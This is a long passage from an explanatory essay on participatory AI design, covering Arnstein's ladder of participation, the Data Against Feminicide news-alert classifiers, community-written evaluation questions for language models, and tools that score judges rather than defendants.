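Arnstein calls the lowest two rungs of her ladder non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. Residents in Philadelphia were able to move up. The city wrote an application of more than 400 pages and asked community leaders to endorse it at a hastily called meeting. The leaders protested, rewrote the section on participation, and got the city to submit their version word for word. Their federation received five of eleven seats on the planning board and more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own organisers and planners. The city's planning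 agency also had to settle any disagreement with the federation before sending a plan to the city council.

However, federal law let the council override a veto. Only about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities shared power to a significant degree, and in all but one of them angry residents had forced the city to negotiate. Arnstein thought partnership worked best when leaders answered to an organised community, were paid for their time, and could hire and fire their own technical experts.

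The ladder is deliberately simple. Arnstein grants that neither residents nor officials are a single bloc and that a realistic ladder might have 150 rungs. She also lists objections to community control, such as higher costs, opportunists who take over, and the possibility that residents get control without enough money to use it. The ladder ranks programmes by how much power residents have, and Arnstein offers little evidence on whether higher-ranked programmes produced better housing or health.

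### What people can decide at each stage

A machine-learning project can rank high on the ladder at one stage and low at the next. As an example, the table shows what the union's members could decide about its classifier for heating complaints.

| Stage | Decision to share | One way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Whether to build anything, and for which complaints | Members vote on a classifier, a lawyer or a campaign before anyone applies for a grant |
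| Data | Whose complaints to use, and who may see them | Tenants consent to each use, and members look for missing buildings and languages |
| Labels | What counts as a heating complaint | Tenants label the same examples and discuss their disagreements in an annotation workshop |
| Objective | Which mistakes are worse, and whom to call first | Members compare pairs of cases, and a programmer turns their choices into weights |
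| Evaluation | How good is good enough, and for whom | Members write test cases and set a minimum result, including for complaints in Spanish |
| Release | Whether to start, change or stop | An elected committee has to approve the launch and can switch the tool off |

Members can help set the objective by comparing cases, although it looks the hardest part to share because it is a formula. Suppose the union scores each household by its days without heat, adds a bonus of *b* days if a baby lives there, and calls the household with the highest score first. One member would put a family with a baby that has gone two days without heat ahead of a single adult who has gone five, so 2 + *b* is more than 5, and *b* is more than 3. If the same member would put an adult who has gone nine days ahead of that family, *b* is less than 7. With enough comparisons, a program can estimate *b* for each member,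 and the union can average the estimates or let each member's model vote on whom to call first.

This method has two weaknesses. Members can only weigh the factors the programmer put into the formula, so if it leaves out disability, the comparisons can't show that disability matters to them. Their views may also change. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reports an interview with a researcher who had used such comparisons to build a system for allocating resources. Many participants changed their priorities during the process. For example, someone who at first wanted resources nearby might come to think that other people's poverty should count. A model trained on a member's early answers would keep voting for opinions the member no longer held, so the union should repeat the exercise.

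The design researchers Bratteteig and Verne doubt that people without technical training can take part in such decisions, arguing that AI is too hard to explain to them and that nobody can judge a design until it has been in use for some time. Hossain and Ahmed (2021), in *Towards a New Participatory Approach for Designing Artificial Intelligence and Data-Driven Technologies*, reply that the difficulty depends on the method. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new complaint by finding the most similar old ones, so the union could show a tenant the three complaints behind a decision. A neural network's decisions can't be explained so simply. If members want to check decisions themselves, they may reasonably prefer the simpler method even if it makes a few more mistakes.

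Proposals differ most over who decides whether a tool is released. Liem, Berry and Macapagal (2024), in *Reclaiming Power over AI*, plan to have queer teenagers design AI tools for HIV prevention. They adopt the idea that if a tool drifts from a community's values, the community should be able to correct it or stop its deployment. Hossain and Ahmed would involve activists and marginalised people in several phases, but only managers allied with them could approve the finished model. On Arnstein's ladder that is placation, even if the managers are sympathetic. Both papers describe plans and report no results.

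The evidence that people can share the earlier stages is better. More than 400 people from over 20 countries have worked in Masakhane, an online community that builds language technology for African languages. According to Birhane and colleagues, members vote on meeting agendas, can object to or veto proposals in forums, and move between roles that range from contributing sentences in their own language to building models. One project produced 46 machine-translation benchmarks covering 39 African languages.

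### How much power participants get

Masakhane is unusual among participatory AI projects. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the researchers. All 80 projects let people influence the user interface, for instance how the system explains its output. Only 8 let them help shape the system's purpose, and only 8 let them influence the type of model, its features, its objective or its thresholds. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects. Of the 68 that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. Only 3 involved community members from beginning to end.

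None of the 80 papers let participants rule out AI. This is partly because of how the papers were selected, since a project whose participants rejected AI was unlikely to produce a paper on designing it. The search also concentrated on computing conferences and may have missed projects run by community groups. But the papers it found were by people who wanted credit for involving participants, so the sample should, if anything, make current practice look better than it is.

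The researchers blamed short deadlines, small budgets and targets set by management. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours, and defended this as better than nothing. But Delgado and colleagues think participation can be worse than nothing if it uses people without giving anything back, or replaces something more serious. *Going public* (2023), based on interviews in commercial AI labs, also reports that participation there was expensive and piecemeal, and gave participants no power to decide.

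Many projects also used stand-ins: teachers for children, actors for patients and, at one company, employees from the same background as its intended users. Design specialists often acted as go-betweens, which left one modeller with little chance to talk to participants. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) gives a more hopeful account of such go-betweens, provided they also teach people about the system and create ways to handle their frustration and dissent.

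*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses "participation" in a wide sense that covers three kinds of involvement. The first is participation as work, which machine learning already depends on. Millions of people do things such as label images for online platforms, solve picture puzzles to prove they are human, or carry phones that report traffic, and much of this happens without consent or pay. Participation as consultation is a short project in which designers gather opinions and then design *for* the people who gave them. Participation as justice is a long partnership in which designers work *with* people and both sides benefit. Sloane and colleagues warn against "participation-washing", in which a show of involvement hides exploitation, and doubt that a commercial machine-learning product can be truly just.

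The argument about scale applies even to companies that mean well. Software makes money because a company can sell it in a new city without developing it again, but participation has to be repeated in each place. Tenants in Detroit can't consent on behalf of tenants in Glasgow, and their labels may be wrong there. A company that wants to grow therefore has a reason to consult people early and then stop. A union that needs a classifier for one city doesn't face this pressure, but it has nobody to share the cost with.

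Birhane and colleagues are more concerned with co-option, the taking over of people's participation for ends that are not theirs. In the 1920s, for example, British colonial officials in Africa ruled through local chiefs, whose involvement made foreign rule look legitimate. Masakhane's participants do make the decisions, but companies with more computing power could later build products on the community's data, keep the profits and become the authorities on African languages. So people can control a process and still lose its benefits, depending on who legally owns the results. Arnstein reprinted a French student poster from 1968 with the same complaint, which conjugates "I participate, you participate" and ends with "they profit".

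Outsiders can check for most of these signs that participation is only a token:

- The organisers can't name a decision that participants changed.
- They settled the purpose before they invited anyone, and building nothing was never an option.
- They picked the participants, who answer to no group that could replace them.
- They met the participants once, or spoke to stand-ins.
- They offer no pay and no independent technical advice.
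- They report how many people came, but not what happened as a result.
- They have no written rule for what happens if participants object.

An underfunded project may show several of these signs without its organisers meaning to deceive anyone. They can still be honest by calling the exercise consultation and saying which decisions they have kept for themselves.

### Freirean design

Even in good participatory projects, technologists usually run the process. *Information Access of the Oppressed*, published in January 2026 by Bhaskar Mitra, Nicola Neophytou and Sireesh Gururaja, objects to this and proposes Freirean design as an alternative for search engines, recommender systems and chatbots.

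Paulo Freire criticised what he called the banking model of education, in which teachers deposit knowledge and students memorise it. He wanted teachers to pose problems and work through them with their students. He objected similarly to liberators who leave the oppressed out of their own liberation. The conviction of the oppressed that they must fight for their liberation, he wrote, is "not a gift bestowed by the revolutionary leadership". He argued that people reach this conviction by examining their own situation, and that those who are merely rescued remain easy to manipulate.

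Mitra and his two co-authors see a similar relation between technologists and users. Search companies track people's clicks and mouse movements, infer what they want and adjust the product, which users can't alter. Making the results fairer doesn't change this relation. The three researchers describe themselves as recovering "converts", Freire's word for people who leave the oppressors' side. He complained that converts talk about the people but do not trust them.

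The three researchers define a user as anyone, however skilled, who needs another person's approval to change a technology. This definition distinguishes their approach from metadesign, an earlier one that also leaves systems unfinished so that users can adapt them. A leading advocate of metadesign wrote that normal users don't generally build tools as well as professionals. The researchers reply that marginalised people often have expertise that professionals overlook, and mainly lack resources and access.

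In Freirean design, technologists present the dangers of a technology as a problem for communities to examine, and leave the platform "underdesigned" so that communities can add their own search components, moderation services and ways of presenting information. The union could do something similar on a small scale by letting tenants add a "mould" category to the classifier, supply examples and retrain it without asking the programmer. Tenants would then have some of the power that Freirean design is meant to give them.

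The paper sets out eight open problems but contains no such system, and nobody had put the method into operation when the paper appeared. Four of the problems concern running a platform: how communities can build on equal terms, how to govern it democratically, how to enforce its rules, and what tools would help people learn about their own oppression. The other four concern defence against government capture, blocking, political and economic pressure, and companies that take without giving back.

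The three researchers also admit several tensions:

- Participation by many communities could slow development. They speculate that communities could build separately, combine one another's work without asking permission, and withdraw their own part from any combination they dislike.
- A protocol, meaning shared technical rules on which anyone can run a service, has no single owner for a government to pressure. But existing hierarchies can reappear among those who use it.
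- Freedom to adapt a system can burden its users. In 2022, people leaving Twitter for Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, first had to choose a server, and many felt unable to.
- Rules need enforcement. A platform must be able to remove images of child abuse, but the means of removal could also serve a censor.
- Law and justice may conflict. They would respect the law "where possible" and put human rights and social justice first.

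Freirean design answers the complaint about token participation better than most proposals. People who can change a system without permission don't depend on whether its makers listen, and in principle this is citizen control. The other criticisms still apply. Three technologists chose the eight problems and decided that the answer was a platform, though a community might prefer a library or a lawyer. Freire's teachers also pose the first problem, so starting this way is acceptable if the community can say no. Building and maintaining software is also much more work than attending a workshop, and it would fall on people with little time or money. Without pay, they would have control of the system but lack the means to use it, and the paper calls for pay but doesn't say where the money would come from.

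A harder problem arises when a community makes a choice that the designers think is oppressive. Suppose members of a religious minority vote to hide information for gay people from their part of the platform. If the vote stands, the platform helps oppress a minority within the minority. If a commitment to emancipation overrides the vote, whoever interprets that commitment becomes the liberator Freire warned about. The three researchers know that oppressors can use the same openings as the oppressed. They look to democratic governance and critical scholarship for help but offer no procedure. Democracies face the same problem and often protect some rights from majority votes. A Freirean platform would need a similar rule, and the people protected by that rule would need to help write it.

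### Justice practitioners write a test for language models

A group can also take control of one stage of a project. In *AI for Abolition?* (2025), Wang, Epps and colleagues worked with practitioners of restorative and transformative justice in the United States. Both approaches respond to harm without relying on punishment. Restorative justice tries to repair the harm, often by bringing together the people who suffered it and those who caused it in a facilitated circle. Transformative justice also looks at the conditions that led to the harm. The researchers wanted to build these practitioners a tool based on a large language model and let them decide how to judge it.

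The researchers interviewed 9 practitioners, who had nearly 100 years of experience between them, and then held a "dreaming session" with 6 of the 9. They first presented their findings so that the practitioners could correct them, and gave a short introduction to AI. The practitioners then split into three groups. Each group imagined how technology might help with a particular conflict, and everyone discussed which features mattered most.

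The team drew six principles from this work and turned them into twelve questions for rating a model's output. The table paraphrases one question for each principle.

| Principle | Question about the output |
|---|---|
| Violence creates more violence | Does it avoid language such as "punishment" and "should"? |
| Harm depends on people's social position | Does it consider unequal power, for example by asking about race or gender? |
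| What people do to themselves, they do to each other | Does it acknowledge that everyone involved is connected? |
| People need each other to be accountable | Does it assume that everyone involved can take responsibility? |
| People can't spread what they don't practise | Does it help practitioners notice their own bias? |
| Laws and rules can be obstacles | Does it recognise when official channels would cause more harm, and help explore alternatives? |

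These questions turn the vague demand that a model share the community's values into something specific enough for people to disagree about particular answers. But they cover only the text. A model could avoid every forbidden word and still give useless advice, and a high score wouldn't show that a circle had gone better.

The practitioners mostly wanted help with routine work, such as agendas, emails, records, and statistics to show funders. They also suggested analysing the tone of sessions and talking with a model afterwards to relieve emotional strain. Wang and colleagues note that none of these uses puts the model in direct contact with people in the circle. But a transcript or an analysis of tone would still use what those people said, and the practitioners were answering on their behalf. Three of the four researchers had experience of such processes, which helps but doesn't replace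 the consent of the people in the circle.

For the evaluation, the team planned to write prompts based on practitioners' real work and run each one ten times per model, because answers vary. Annotators would choose the better of two outputs, rate both on a five-point scale for each value, and highlight the passages behind their ratings. Ratings by experts in the field would be the standard. The team would test increasingly complex models and prefer the simplest and most accessible one that met the community's needs, since groups like this have little money. The rule is sensible, but the first models on the list included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all large commercial systems. A set of templates is the simplest candidate for agendas and emails and would be a useful comparison.

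When the paper appeared, the team was still collecting examples of practitioners' work. It had not written the prompts, tested any models, gathered ratings or analysed results, so it could not yet say which model was adequate. It doesn't appear to have published results since. *Avriel Epps*, Echoing Green's profile of Wang's co-author, lists a 2025 fellowship for AI4Abolition, which Epps leads. The organisation's main project is now JusticeGPT. Data for Black Lives describes it as a tool still in design, intended to support conflict resolution and healing among young people of colour affected by the justice system. That purpose seems to go well beyond agendas and emails. If young people are to use the tool themselves, they need a say in the rating questions, because practitioners shaped those questions for an assistant to practitioners.

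## A worked case: finding news of feminicide with activists

Data Against Feminicide has lasted longer than many participatory projects, which never get past a plan or a short pilot. Since 2021, activists have used its software to find news of women whose deaths may be connected with their gender, and the researchers who built the software have published its failures as well as its successes. The project's four leaders include Catherine D'Ignazio, co-author of *Data Feminism*, and Helena Suárez Val, who has recorded killings of women in Uruguay since 2015. In Ars Electronica's *Honorary Mention*, an arts award, the leaders explain that the project supports people who already collect data and collects none itself.

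### Why official counts fall short

Feminicide is the gender-related killing of women and girls. Feminist scholars writing in English called it "femicide". Latin American activists and scholars adapted the word to include the role of the state, which may ignore such killings, fail to investigate them or collude in them (D'Ignazio, Cruxên and colleagues, 2022, *Feminicide and counterdata production*).

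Governments count homicides, but their records often lack the details needed to identify feminicides. An estimated 81,100 women and girls were intentionally killed worldwide in 2021. According to *Strategies to overcome barriers to the statistical representation of femicide data*, 45% of these cases had too little information to tell whether gender played a part. *Understudied and underaddressed* lists details that are typically missing, such as the relationship between killer and victim, earlier harassment or violence, and signs of sexual violence.

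Legal definitions also limit which killings are counted. Official data in the European Union tend to cover only killings by partners. In Brazil, a project called Uma por Uma ("one by one") documented dozens more gender-related killings than the authorities classified as feminicides. AymurAI, a tool built with Latin American courts, helps extract some of the missing detail from court files.

Activists respond by gathering counterdata. Queen Mary University of London's *Data activism against feminicide* reports more than 180 initiatives that produce data on gender-related violence. One of them, a Latin American map by MundoSur, showed 4,855 feminicides, at least 1,000 more than official records, according to StopVAW's *Tool Reveals Hidden Toll of Femicides in LATAM Beyond Official Statistics* (2025). Governments may have missed some of the additional deaths altogether. Others may be missing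 from official records because activists often count killings that a national law does not define as feminicide.

### What activists do by hand

In 2020 D'Ignazio and her co-authors interviewed 15 people from ten monitoring projects in six countries. Suárez Val, one of the researchers, was also an interviewee. Seven of the projects relied mainly on news reports, which required a lot of searching and reading.

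A search for "woman killed" returns too many results, so activists look for phrases such as "stabbed to death" or "husband kills wife", and for the prejudiced language newspapers use. Suárez Val's query combines words for killing with words for women and girls, and includes "man dressed as a woman" to catch reports on murdered trans women. Even a careful query returns deaths in other countries and violent deaths unrelated to gender, and someone has to read enough of each story to rule it out. Google Alerts, a free service that emails new search results, sends many duplicates and few stories from small local outlets. Two interviewees had given up on automated alerts.

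Activists copy the details of each qualifying case into a spreadsheet or database, and choosing the columns involves political judgement. Dawn Wilcox, a school nurse in Texas who runs Women Count USA, stopped recording how many children each woman had because she thought the women mattered for their own sake. The Sovereign Bodies Institute records missing and murdered Indigenous women, girls and two-spirit people (a term some Indigenous North Americans use for people outside the categories of man and woman). It notes whether a killing took place within 50 miles of an extractive industry, because Indigenous communities and researchers have linked such industries to sexual violence and trafficking.

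Entries also need revising, because first reports are often wrong and a woman who survives an attack may die of her injuries later. Publication can do harm too. Cuántas Más, a Bolivian group, took its map offline when members realised it might stigmatise parts of the country.

All the interviewees found the work distressing, and several said they had cried over it. They saw the lists as more than statistics. Wilcox spends hours looking for a photograph of each woman. Annita Lucchesi of the Sovereign Bodies Institute recalled a daughter who wept at the prospect of seeing her mother in the database, because her mother had always felt that she did not matter. "To finally count to someone meant everything to her," Lucchesi said.

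### What the activists turned down

The researchers' first idea was a system that would find cases, verify them and enter them in the database automatically. The activists objected because they felt that witnessing each death, with its emotional burden, was an important part of the work, D'Ignazio recalled in MIT News' *3 Questions*. Full automation would also have required a single definition of feminicide, but laws and activist groups use several. The software they agreed on finds likely stories, and a person reads them and decides which count as feminicide.

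The activists thus changed the purpose of the system, which participants in AI projects rarely get to do. However, the researchers had a technology in mind before they consulted anyone. *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection* (Dogan, 2022) describes even the first interviews as research into the context for machine-learning tools. The researchers then worked most closely with two groups to design a browser extension that highlights names, places, ages and dates in an article, and a system that sends alerts by email.

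### How the email alerts work

Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, in *News as Data for Activists*, describe how a story gets from a news site to an activist's inbox:

1. **Query.** An activist sets up a project by choosing search terms, a language, a region and a delivery time.
2. **Collection.** Every day the system runs the query on Media Cloud, an academic archive that gathers stories from more than 60,000 online sources. It can also use Google Alerts and NewsCatcher, a paid service.
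3. **Text extraction.** A program downloads each web page and picks out the article and its publication date.
4. **Classification.** A classifier scores the story's relevance, and the system keeps it if the score is above the project's threshold, 0.75 by default.
5. **Names and ages.** Another program finds the people, ages and dates in the text, which are the details activists look for when they review an article.
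6. **Grouping.** The system puts stories together as one event if their titles, publication dates and extracted details are similar enough. Activists had asked for this because reading many accounts of the same death was exhausting.
7. **Email.** The activist receives links to the new stories and can look through older ones on a website.

The classifier in the 2021 pilot was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds. A typical version gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in an article to get a total *z*, and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−*z*). Suppose every article starts at −1.6, "ex-husband" adds 1.5 and "stabbed" adds 0.9. An article with both words has a *z* of 0.8 and scores 0.69, which is below the cutoff of 0.75, so the system discards it. If the article also mentions a restraining order, which adds another 0.8,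 it scores 0.83 and the system shows it to the activist. The default English and Spanish models each learned their real weights from about 400 hand-labelled articles.

Dogan reports that the pilot model had 81% accuracy and 93% recall on 74 articles it had not seen in training. It therefore classified about 60 correctly and 14 incorrectly. At that recall, it missed at most five relevant articles, so at least nine of its errors were false alarms. This balance is reasonable for activists who would rather read an irrelevant story than miss a death, but 74 articles is a very small test.

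### From 15,000 stories to 141

By 2022 the researchers had helped 26 groups set up projects. Almost 100 projects were running, and together they took in around 100,000 stories a day.

Women Count USA accounted for a large share of these stories because Wilcox had chosen a broad query across more than 10,000 American sources. The query matched roughly 15,000 stories a day in Media Cloud, and the classifier passed 0.94% of them, or about 141. Mumalá, which monitors feminicide in Argentina, searched only a few hundred sources and matched about 800 stories a day. The classifier passed 9% of them, or about 72. The two groups had different queries and sources, so the higher percentage doesn't mean the Argentine model was better.

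Wilcox's query finds more stories than anyone could read without the classifier. Even 141 stories are a lot, although grouping them by event reduces the number of separate cases. How many of the 141 are relevant depends on how many of the 15,000 are. If 100 of the 15,000 concern feminicide and the classifier finds 93 of them, the other 48 are false alarms and precision is 66%. If only 50 are relevant and it finds 47, there are 94 false alarms and precision falls to 33%. Bhargava and colleagues say that combining the query and classifier made the results more precise, but they don't give a figure.

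### Groups for whom the general model failed

Seven groups tried the tools for eight weeks in spring 2021. Three in Latin America and one in the United States tracked all feminicides in their area. The other three, all in the United States, tracked killings of Black women, killings of Black women in incidents involving police officers, and missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls.

Each week the groups rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the tools had made finding and recording cases easier or less taxing. The groups tracking all feminicides averaged 3.86. The group tracking killings of Black women averaged 2.83, the one concerned with police officers 2.75, and the one tracking Indigenous women and girls 2.55. In some weeks these three groups found no cases through the alerts, and they reported losing time because so many alerts were irrelevant. The sample is small, but the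 ratings match what the groups told the researchers in discussion.

Dogan suggests several causes. The training data may have included too few articles about Black and Indigenous women, and the search query may have missed some stories. Journalists also write differently about these victims, and often don't write about them at all. Bhargava and colleagues report the same failure for groups that track killings of trans women, whom news reports often misgender.

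The problem is worse for groups that track rare cases. Suppose 141 stories get through in a day, all of them about feminicides, and two concern Indigenous women. The group that tracks those deaths still has to read the other 139. A model can therefore do its assigned task perfectly and have a precision of 1.4% for that group. The groups needed models trained for a different task, as well as better training data.

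Involving activists did not prevent this failure, but the weekly surveys and meetings revealed it within two months. Dogan concludes that participatory methods can't fully make up for the weaknesses of machine learning.

The researchers then built two-stage hybrid models. For police killings of women, they trained one model on all the articles to recognise police violence, and a second only on articles about police violence to separate feminicides from other cases. All the second model's training examples bear on the harder distinction, and the model doesn't learn to rely on words such as "husband" that help identify most feminicides but not these. One natural way to combine the models is to multiply their scores. A story that scores 0.9 for police violence and 0.9 for feminicide would get 0.81 and pass the default threshold, while one that scores 0.9 and 0.3 would get 0.27 and fail.

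Suresh and colleagues (2022) describe in *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* how the team behind these models collected and labelled data in rounds. In each round, the team targeted the models' weaknesses and asked again whom the word "feminicide" included. They evaluated the models with numerical tests and by asking the activists whether the results were relevant to their work. Bhargava and colleagues report that, in the first evaluations, the specialised models returned a much higher share of relevant stories than the general one had.

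This is a strong reason to build separate models for groups that face several oppressions at once. Still, a classifier can't identify a victim as Indigenous if the article doesn't mention it, and it can't find a killing that no newspaper covered. The Sovereign Bodies Institute and a group that monitors police killings of Black women therefore use news only to supplement court records, social media and what families tell them.

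### Stories the system cannot reach

Media Cloud finds most of its stories through RSS feeds, which are lists of new articles that websites publish for other programs to read. Fewer sites now maintain these feeds, and many very small outlets never had the staff for it. Several Black and Indigenous outlets that activists wanted to follow published only on Facebook, in text-message groups, as PDF files or on paper. These gaps most hurt the groups for whom the general classifier also worked worst.

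In late 2021 and early 2022, Media Cloud broke down, the alerts delivered nothing for more than three months, and use of the system dropped. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that such an outage has ethical consequences when activists rely on a tool, and that hosting the tool on university servers leaves open who should own and maintain it in the long run.

The team has since worked with five Brazilian organisations on a Portuguese model and with Femicide Count Kenya on a Swahili one. In its user guide, Data Against Feminicide tells activists that the Spanish, Portuguese and English models were trained mostly on news from the Americas, and the Swahili model on news from Kenya and Tanzania. Someone could use the English model to monitor English-language media in Iran, but it might miss forms of feminicide that were rare in its training data. Each project also works in only one language,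 so a group in a multilingual country has to set up several.

### What the alerts have changed

The evidence is fairly good for the first two links in the chain of effects and thin for the other two. The table separates what activists have said from what researchers have measured or counted.

| Link | What activists report | What researchers measured or counted |
|---|---|---|
| The tool works | Groups tracking all feminicides found several cases a week, some of which they would otherwise have missed | 81% accuracy and 93% recall on 74 articles; a higher share of relevant stories from specialised models |
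| People use it | It saves time and spares them some distress | 26 groups and almost 100 projects by 2022; a drop in use during the outage |
| Decisions change | They can follow up on the cases they find | No count of changes in what editors, police or legislators do |
| Conditions change | Nothing about the alerts in particular | No measurement |

Some activists were enthusiastic about the tool. Mujeres de Negro Rosario, an Argentine group, called it "marvelous". Wilcox once wrote that she had found 38 cases in a week, "from sources I had never seen before!" These comments are good evidence that the tool was useful to these activists, who knew the work well and had tried other methods. But they were giving their comments to the researchers who had built the tool, and those researchers chose which comments to publish.

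A group could easily test the alerts by having volunteers search by hand for a month without looking at the emails. If the volunteers find 40 cases and the alerts found 30 of them, the alerts' recall is about 75% for cases that a person can find. Recall across all killings would be lower, because neither method would catch those that went unreported. The volunteers could also record their hours to check whether the tool saves time, which is the easiest claim to check.

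The third link is harder to test because the tool is a small part of a long effort. D'Ignazio says that journalists now turn to activists as authorities on feminicide, and mass protests helped bring about laws against it in Latin America. But activists were keeping lists and governments were passing laws well before the alerts existed. To credit the software with a policy change, someone would have to show that the cases it added affected the argument.

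It would be unfair to expect an email service to reduce the number of killings, and D'Ignazio doesn't promise that it will. The chapter on designing the tools in her book *Counting Feminicide* opens with a deliberately absurd news item announcing that an "MIT professor has solved feminicide", according to a review by Yuce (2026). A better test might be whether more families see their relatives' deaths recorded accurately and respectfully. Lucchesi's account of the daughter suggests that this can matter a great deal to them. But that account concerns the institute's own database, and nobody has measured how much the alerts contribute to such cases.

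### Labelling the news together

The alerts also do not improve the journalism they rely on. Newspapers often blame women for their own deaths, excuse the killers or treat each case as an isolated tragedy. Five of the project's researchers and a new colleague asked whether technology could help journalists do better. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first stage, in which 79 people from 35 countries helped define good and bad reporting and label examples of it. Most were activists, journalists or researchers. The examples might later be used to train a model that points out victim-blaming to an editor.

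| Stage | Languages | People | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory workshop, December 2024 | Spanish, English, Portuguese | 50 | None |
| Second workshop, May 2025 | Spanish | About 30 | $60, or $100 for leading a discussion group |
| Second workshop, July 2025 | English | 14 | The same |
| Labelling at home | Spanish, English | 18 and 10 | $40, plus $50 to $150 for those who labelled more articles |

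Companies usually give annotators a fixed set of categories and discourage discussion. Here the researchers drafted the categories from existing guidelines, and participants changed them, adding the use of the passive voice to excuse a killer and too much attention to the perpetrator. In one group, participants found as many as six further problems in an article that the researchers had labelled as a demonstration.

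The researchers first wanted one set of categories for all three languages, but this proved impractical. An English example of sensational language, "passionate outburst", became "crimen pasional" in Spanish, a phrase long used to excuse such killings. Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact place of a crime, because practice differs between countries. A majority vote would have hidden the reasons for this disagreement.

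For the second round, the researchers held separate workshops in Spanish and English and put participants in small groups by country or region. Most of the Spanish speakers came from Latin America and had enough in common to reach a working agreement. For example, some explained that a reference to "machete blows" carries a stigma in the Caribbean, so the participants revised the category for language that presents people as outsiders. The English speakers came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and most spoke English as a second language. They learned from one another's differences but found it much harder to agree on categories.

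Gao and colleagues call such a working agreement a "tactical consensus". People negotiate it for one purpose and context so that the software has the consistent labels it needs. Tenants could likewise agree to count a window that won't shut as a heating complaint for this winter's list, without settling what a heating complaint is in general. The idea is useful because it makes each label a decision that people can reopen. But the researchers acknowledge that agreement was easier here because the participants shared feminist commitments. A group with deeper conflicts might reach a consensus only because its weaker members gave up.

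The researchers found it difficult to share decisions about payment. They promised to pay people for labelling at home but didn't initially say how much. They considered asking participants to help set the rates but decided against it because university budgets and payment systems left little room for change. Participants labelled between 1 and 60 articles each. Labelling one article earned $40, while labelling 60 earned at most $190, or about $3.20 an article. As the researchers intended, the scheme rewarded taking part more than volume, but this meant the most productive annotators earned the least per article. Some participants also had to wait for their money because the universities were poorly prepared to pay people in so many countries.

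The 28 annotators labelled an average of 15.5 articles each, or about 430 sets of labels in total. That is roughly the number of articles used to build one of the default alert models. Preparing and running the process took about a year. A commercial platform might have supplied the labels in a week, but the argument about machetes probably would not have come up.

The researchers were hopeful about AI at first, partly because the alerts had gone well, but became less sure as the work went on. Participants thought of many possible tools but worried that AI would make stories more alike, take the humanity out of the writing and introduce false information. One participant hoped that producing the data would teach people to read the news critically, so that "the AI system itself may ultimately be unnecessary". The researchers left open whether to use AI at all.

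A feedback survey gives some support to that participant's hope. Respondents gave an average of 4.6 out of 5 when asked whether they had gained knowledge relevant to their work. But they had joined largely to learn about feminist AI, so they were a receptive audience, and the survey doesn't show whether any journalist went on to write differently. The categories could already help journalists write differently without a model. A newspaper could print them as a checklist for an editor to go through before publishing a report of a killing.

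## Turning machine learning on institutions and their records

The feminicide alerts search newspapers because official records leave so much out. Other projects use official records, such as property deeds, court rulings and complaints against the police. These often show how an institution has treated people, but outsiders struggle to obtain them. Machine learning helps mainly once they have the records, by going through more of them than anyone has time to read.

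### Studying up

In 1972 the anthropologist Laura Nader urged her colleagues, who mostly studied people with little power, to "study up" by examining the powerful. *Studying up* (Barabas et al., 2020) applies this advice to research on fair algorithms. Its example is the risk scores that some American courts use before trial. Researchers have long disputed whether these scores are fair to Black defendants, but they have seldom questioned whether defendants are the right people to score. *Beyond Algorithmic Bias* (2021) extends the idea to technology companies, regulators and anyone else who gains most from an algorithm.

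*The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process* describes a tool that scores judges rather than defendants. Defendants who can't pay the bail a judge sets stay in jail. In the place the researchers studied, a judge has to set bail within 24 hours of an arrest and review the decision if the person is still in jail 24 hours later. The researchers therefore counted any detention of more than 48 hours as the judge's "failure to adhere" to the Constitution. The phrase is a play on "failure to appear", the usual term for missing a court date.

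| Choice | Usual risk score | Judge risk tool |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The defendant missed a court date | The judge's decision kept someone in jail for more than 48 hours |
| Data | What courts record about defendants | Records of bail decisions, plus judges' age, marital status and education, which the researchers looked up online |
| User | The judge | Anyone who wants to test the model |

Given one decision that led to a long detention and one that didn't, the model scores the first higher 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers say this is better than the 66.4% of a widely used defendant score. They also compare it with the 65% accuracy of COMPAS, another such score, but accuracy is a different measure. The first comparison proves little too, because long detentions may be easier to predict than missed court dates. A judge could also dispute the label by arguing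 that some long detentions are constitutional.

The tool is more convincing as an argument. A judge who finds it absurd to hold marital status against judges has reason to ask why courts use similar facts about defendants.

An institution can also study its own powerful members. In *Predicting Police Misconduct*, Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024) found that police misconduct is partly predictable, and that preventive help for high-risk officers would cover its cost to the public. It would do so even if a department chose the officers by counting past complaints, which predicts misconduct less well than machine learning but is cheaper. The department is the user here and decides what happens to the officers and whether anyone else learns their scores.

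### Getting hold of the records

People who want to study officials usually need records that the officials control. The researchers who scored judges originally had permission to use a state's court data to study bail, but the state paused that study because it considered questions about judges' behaviour too politically risky. The researchers later reused the data for their tool. In New York and Massachusetts, volunteers sit in courtrooms and write down what the courts won't release.

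*Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024) names access to data as one of the main obstacles to studying whether judges are impartial. Most studies cover either high courts, whose data are available, or a few lower courts. The law can also restrict this work. France has banned algorithmic tools that predict or evaluate judges' behaviour.

Outsiders can demand an agency's files under public-records laws or negotiate an agreement with the agency. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) used repeated public-records requests to build a database of about 95,000 people in California's prisons. The database supports claims of racial bias in sentencing under the state's Racial Justice Act. An agreement commonly supplies more variables, such as gender and risk scores, but it binds researchers to terms on how they store and use the data,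 whereas records released on request come with permission to publish.

### Racial covenants in Santa Clara County

One project, which depended entirely on an agreement, dealt with racial covenants, which are clauses in property deeds that forbid people of certain races to buy, rent or live on the land. One deed from 1940 in Santa Clara County, California, excludes everyone "not of the Caucasian Race" except residents' servants. The US Supreme Court made such clauses unenforceable in 1948, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 made them illegal. But they were written to bind all later owners, so they stay in the records when a property changes hands.

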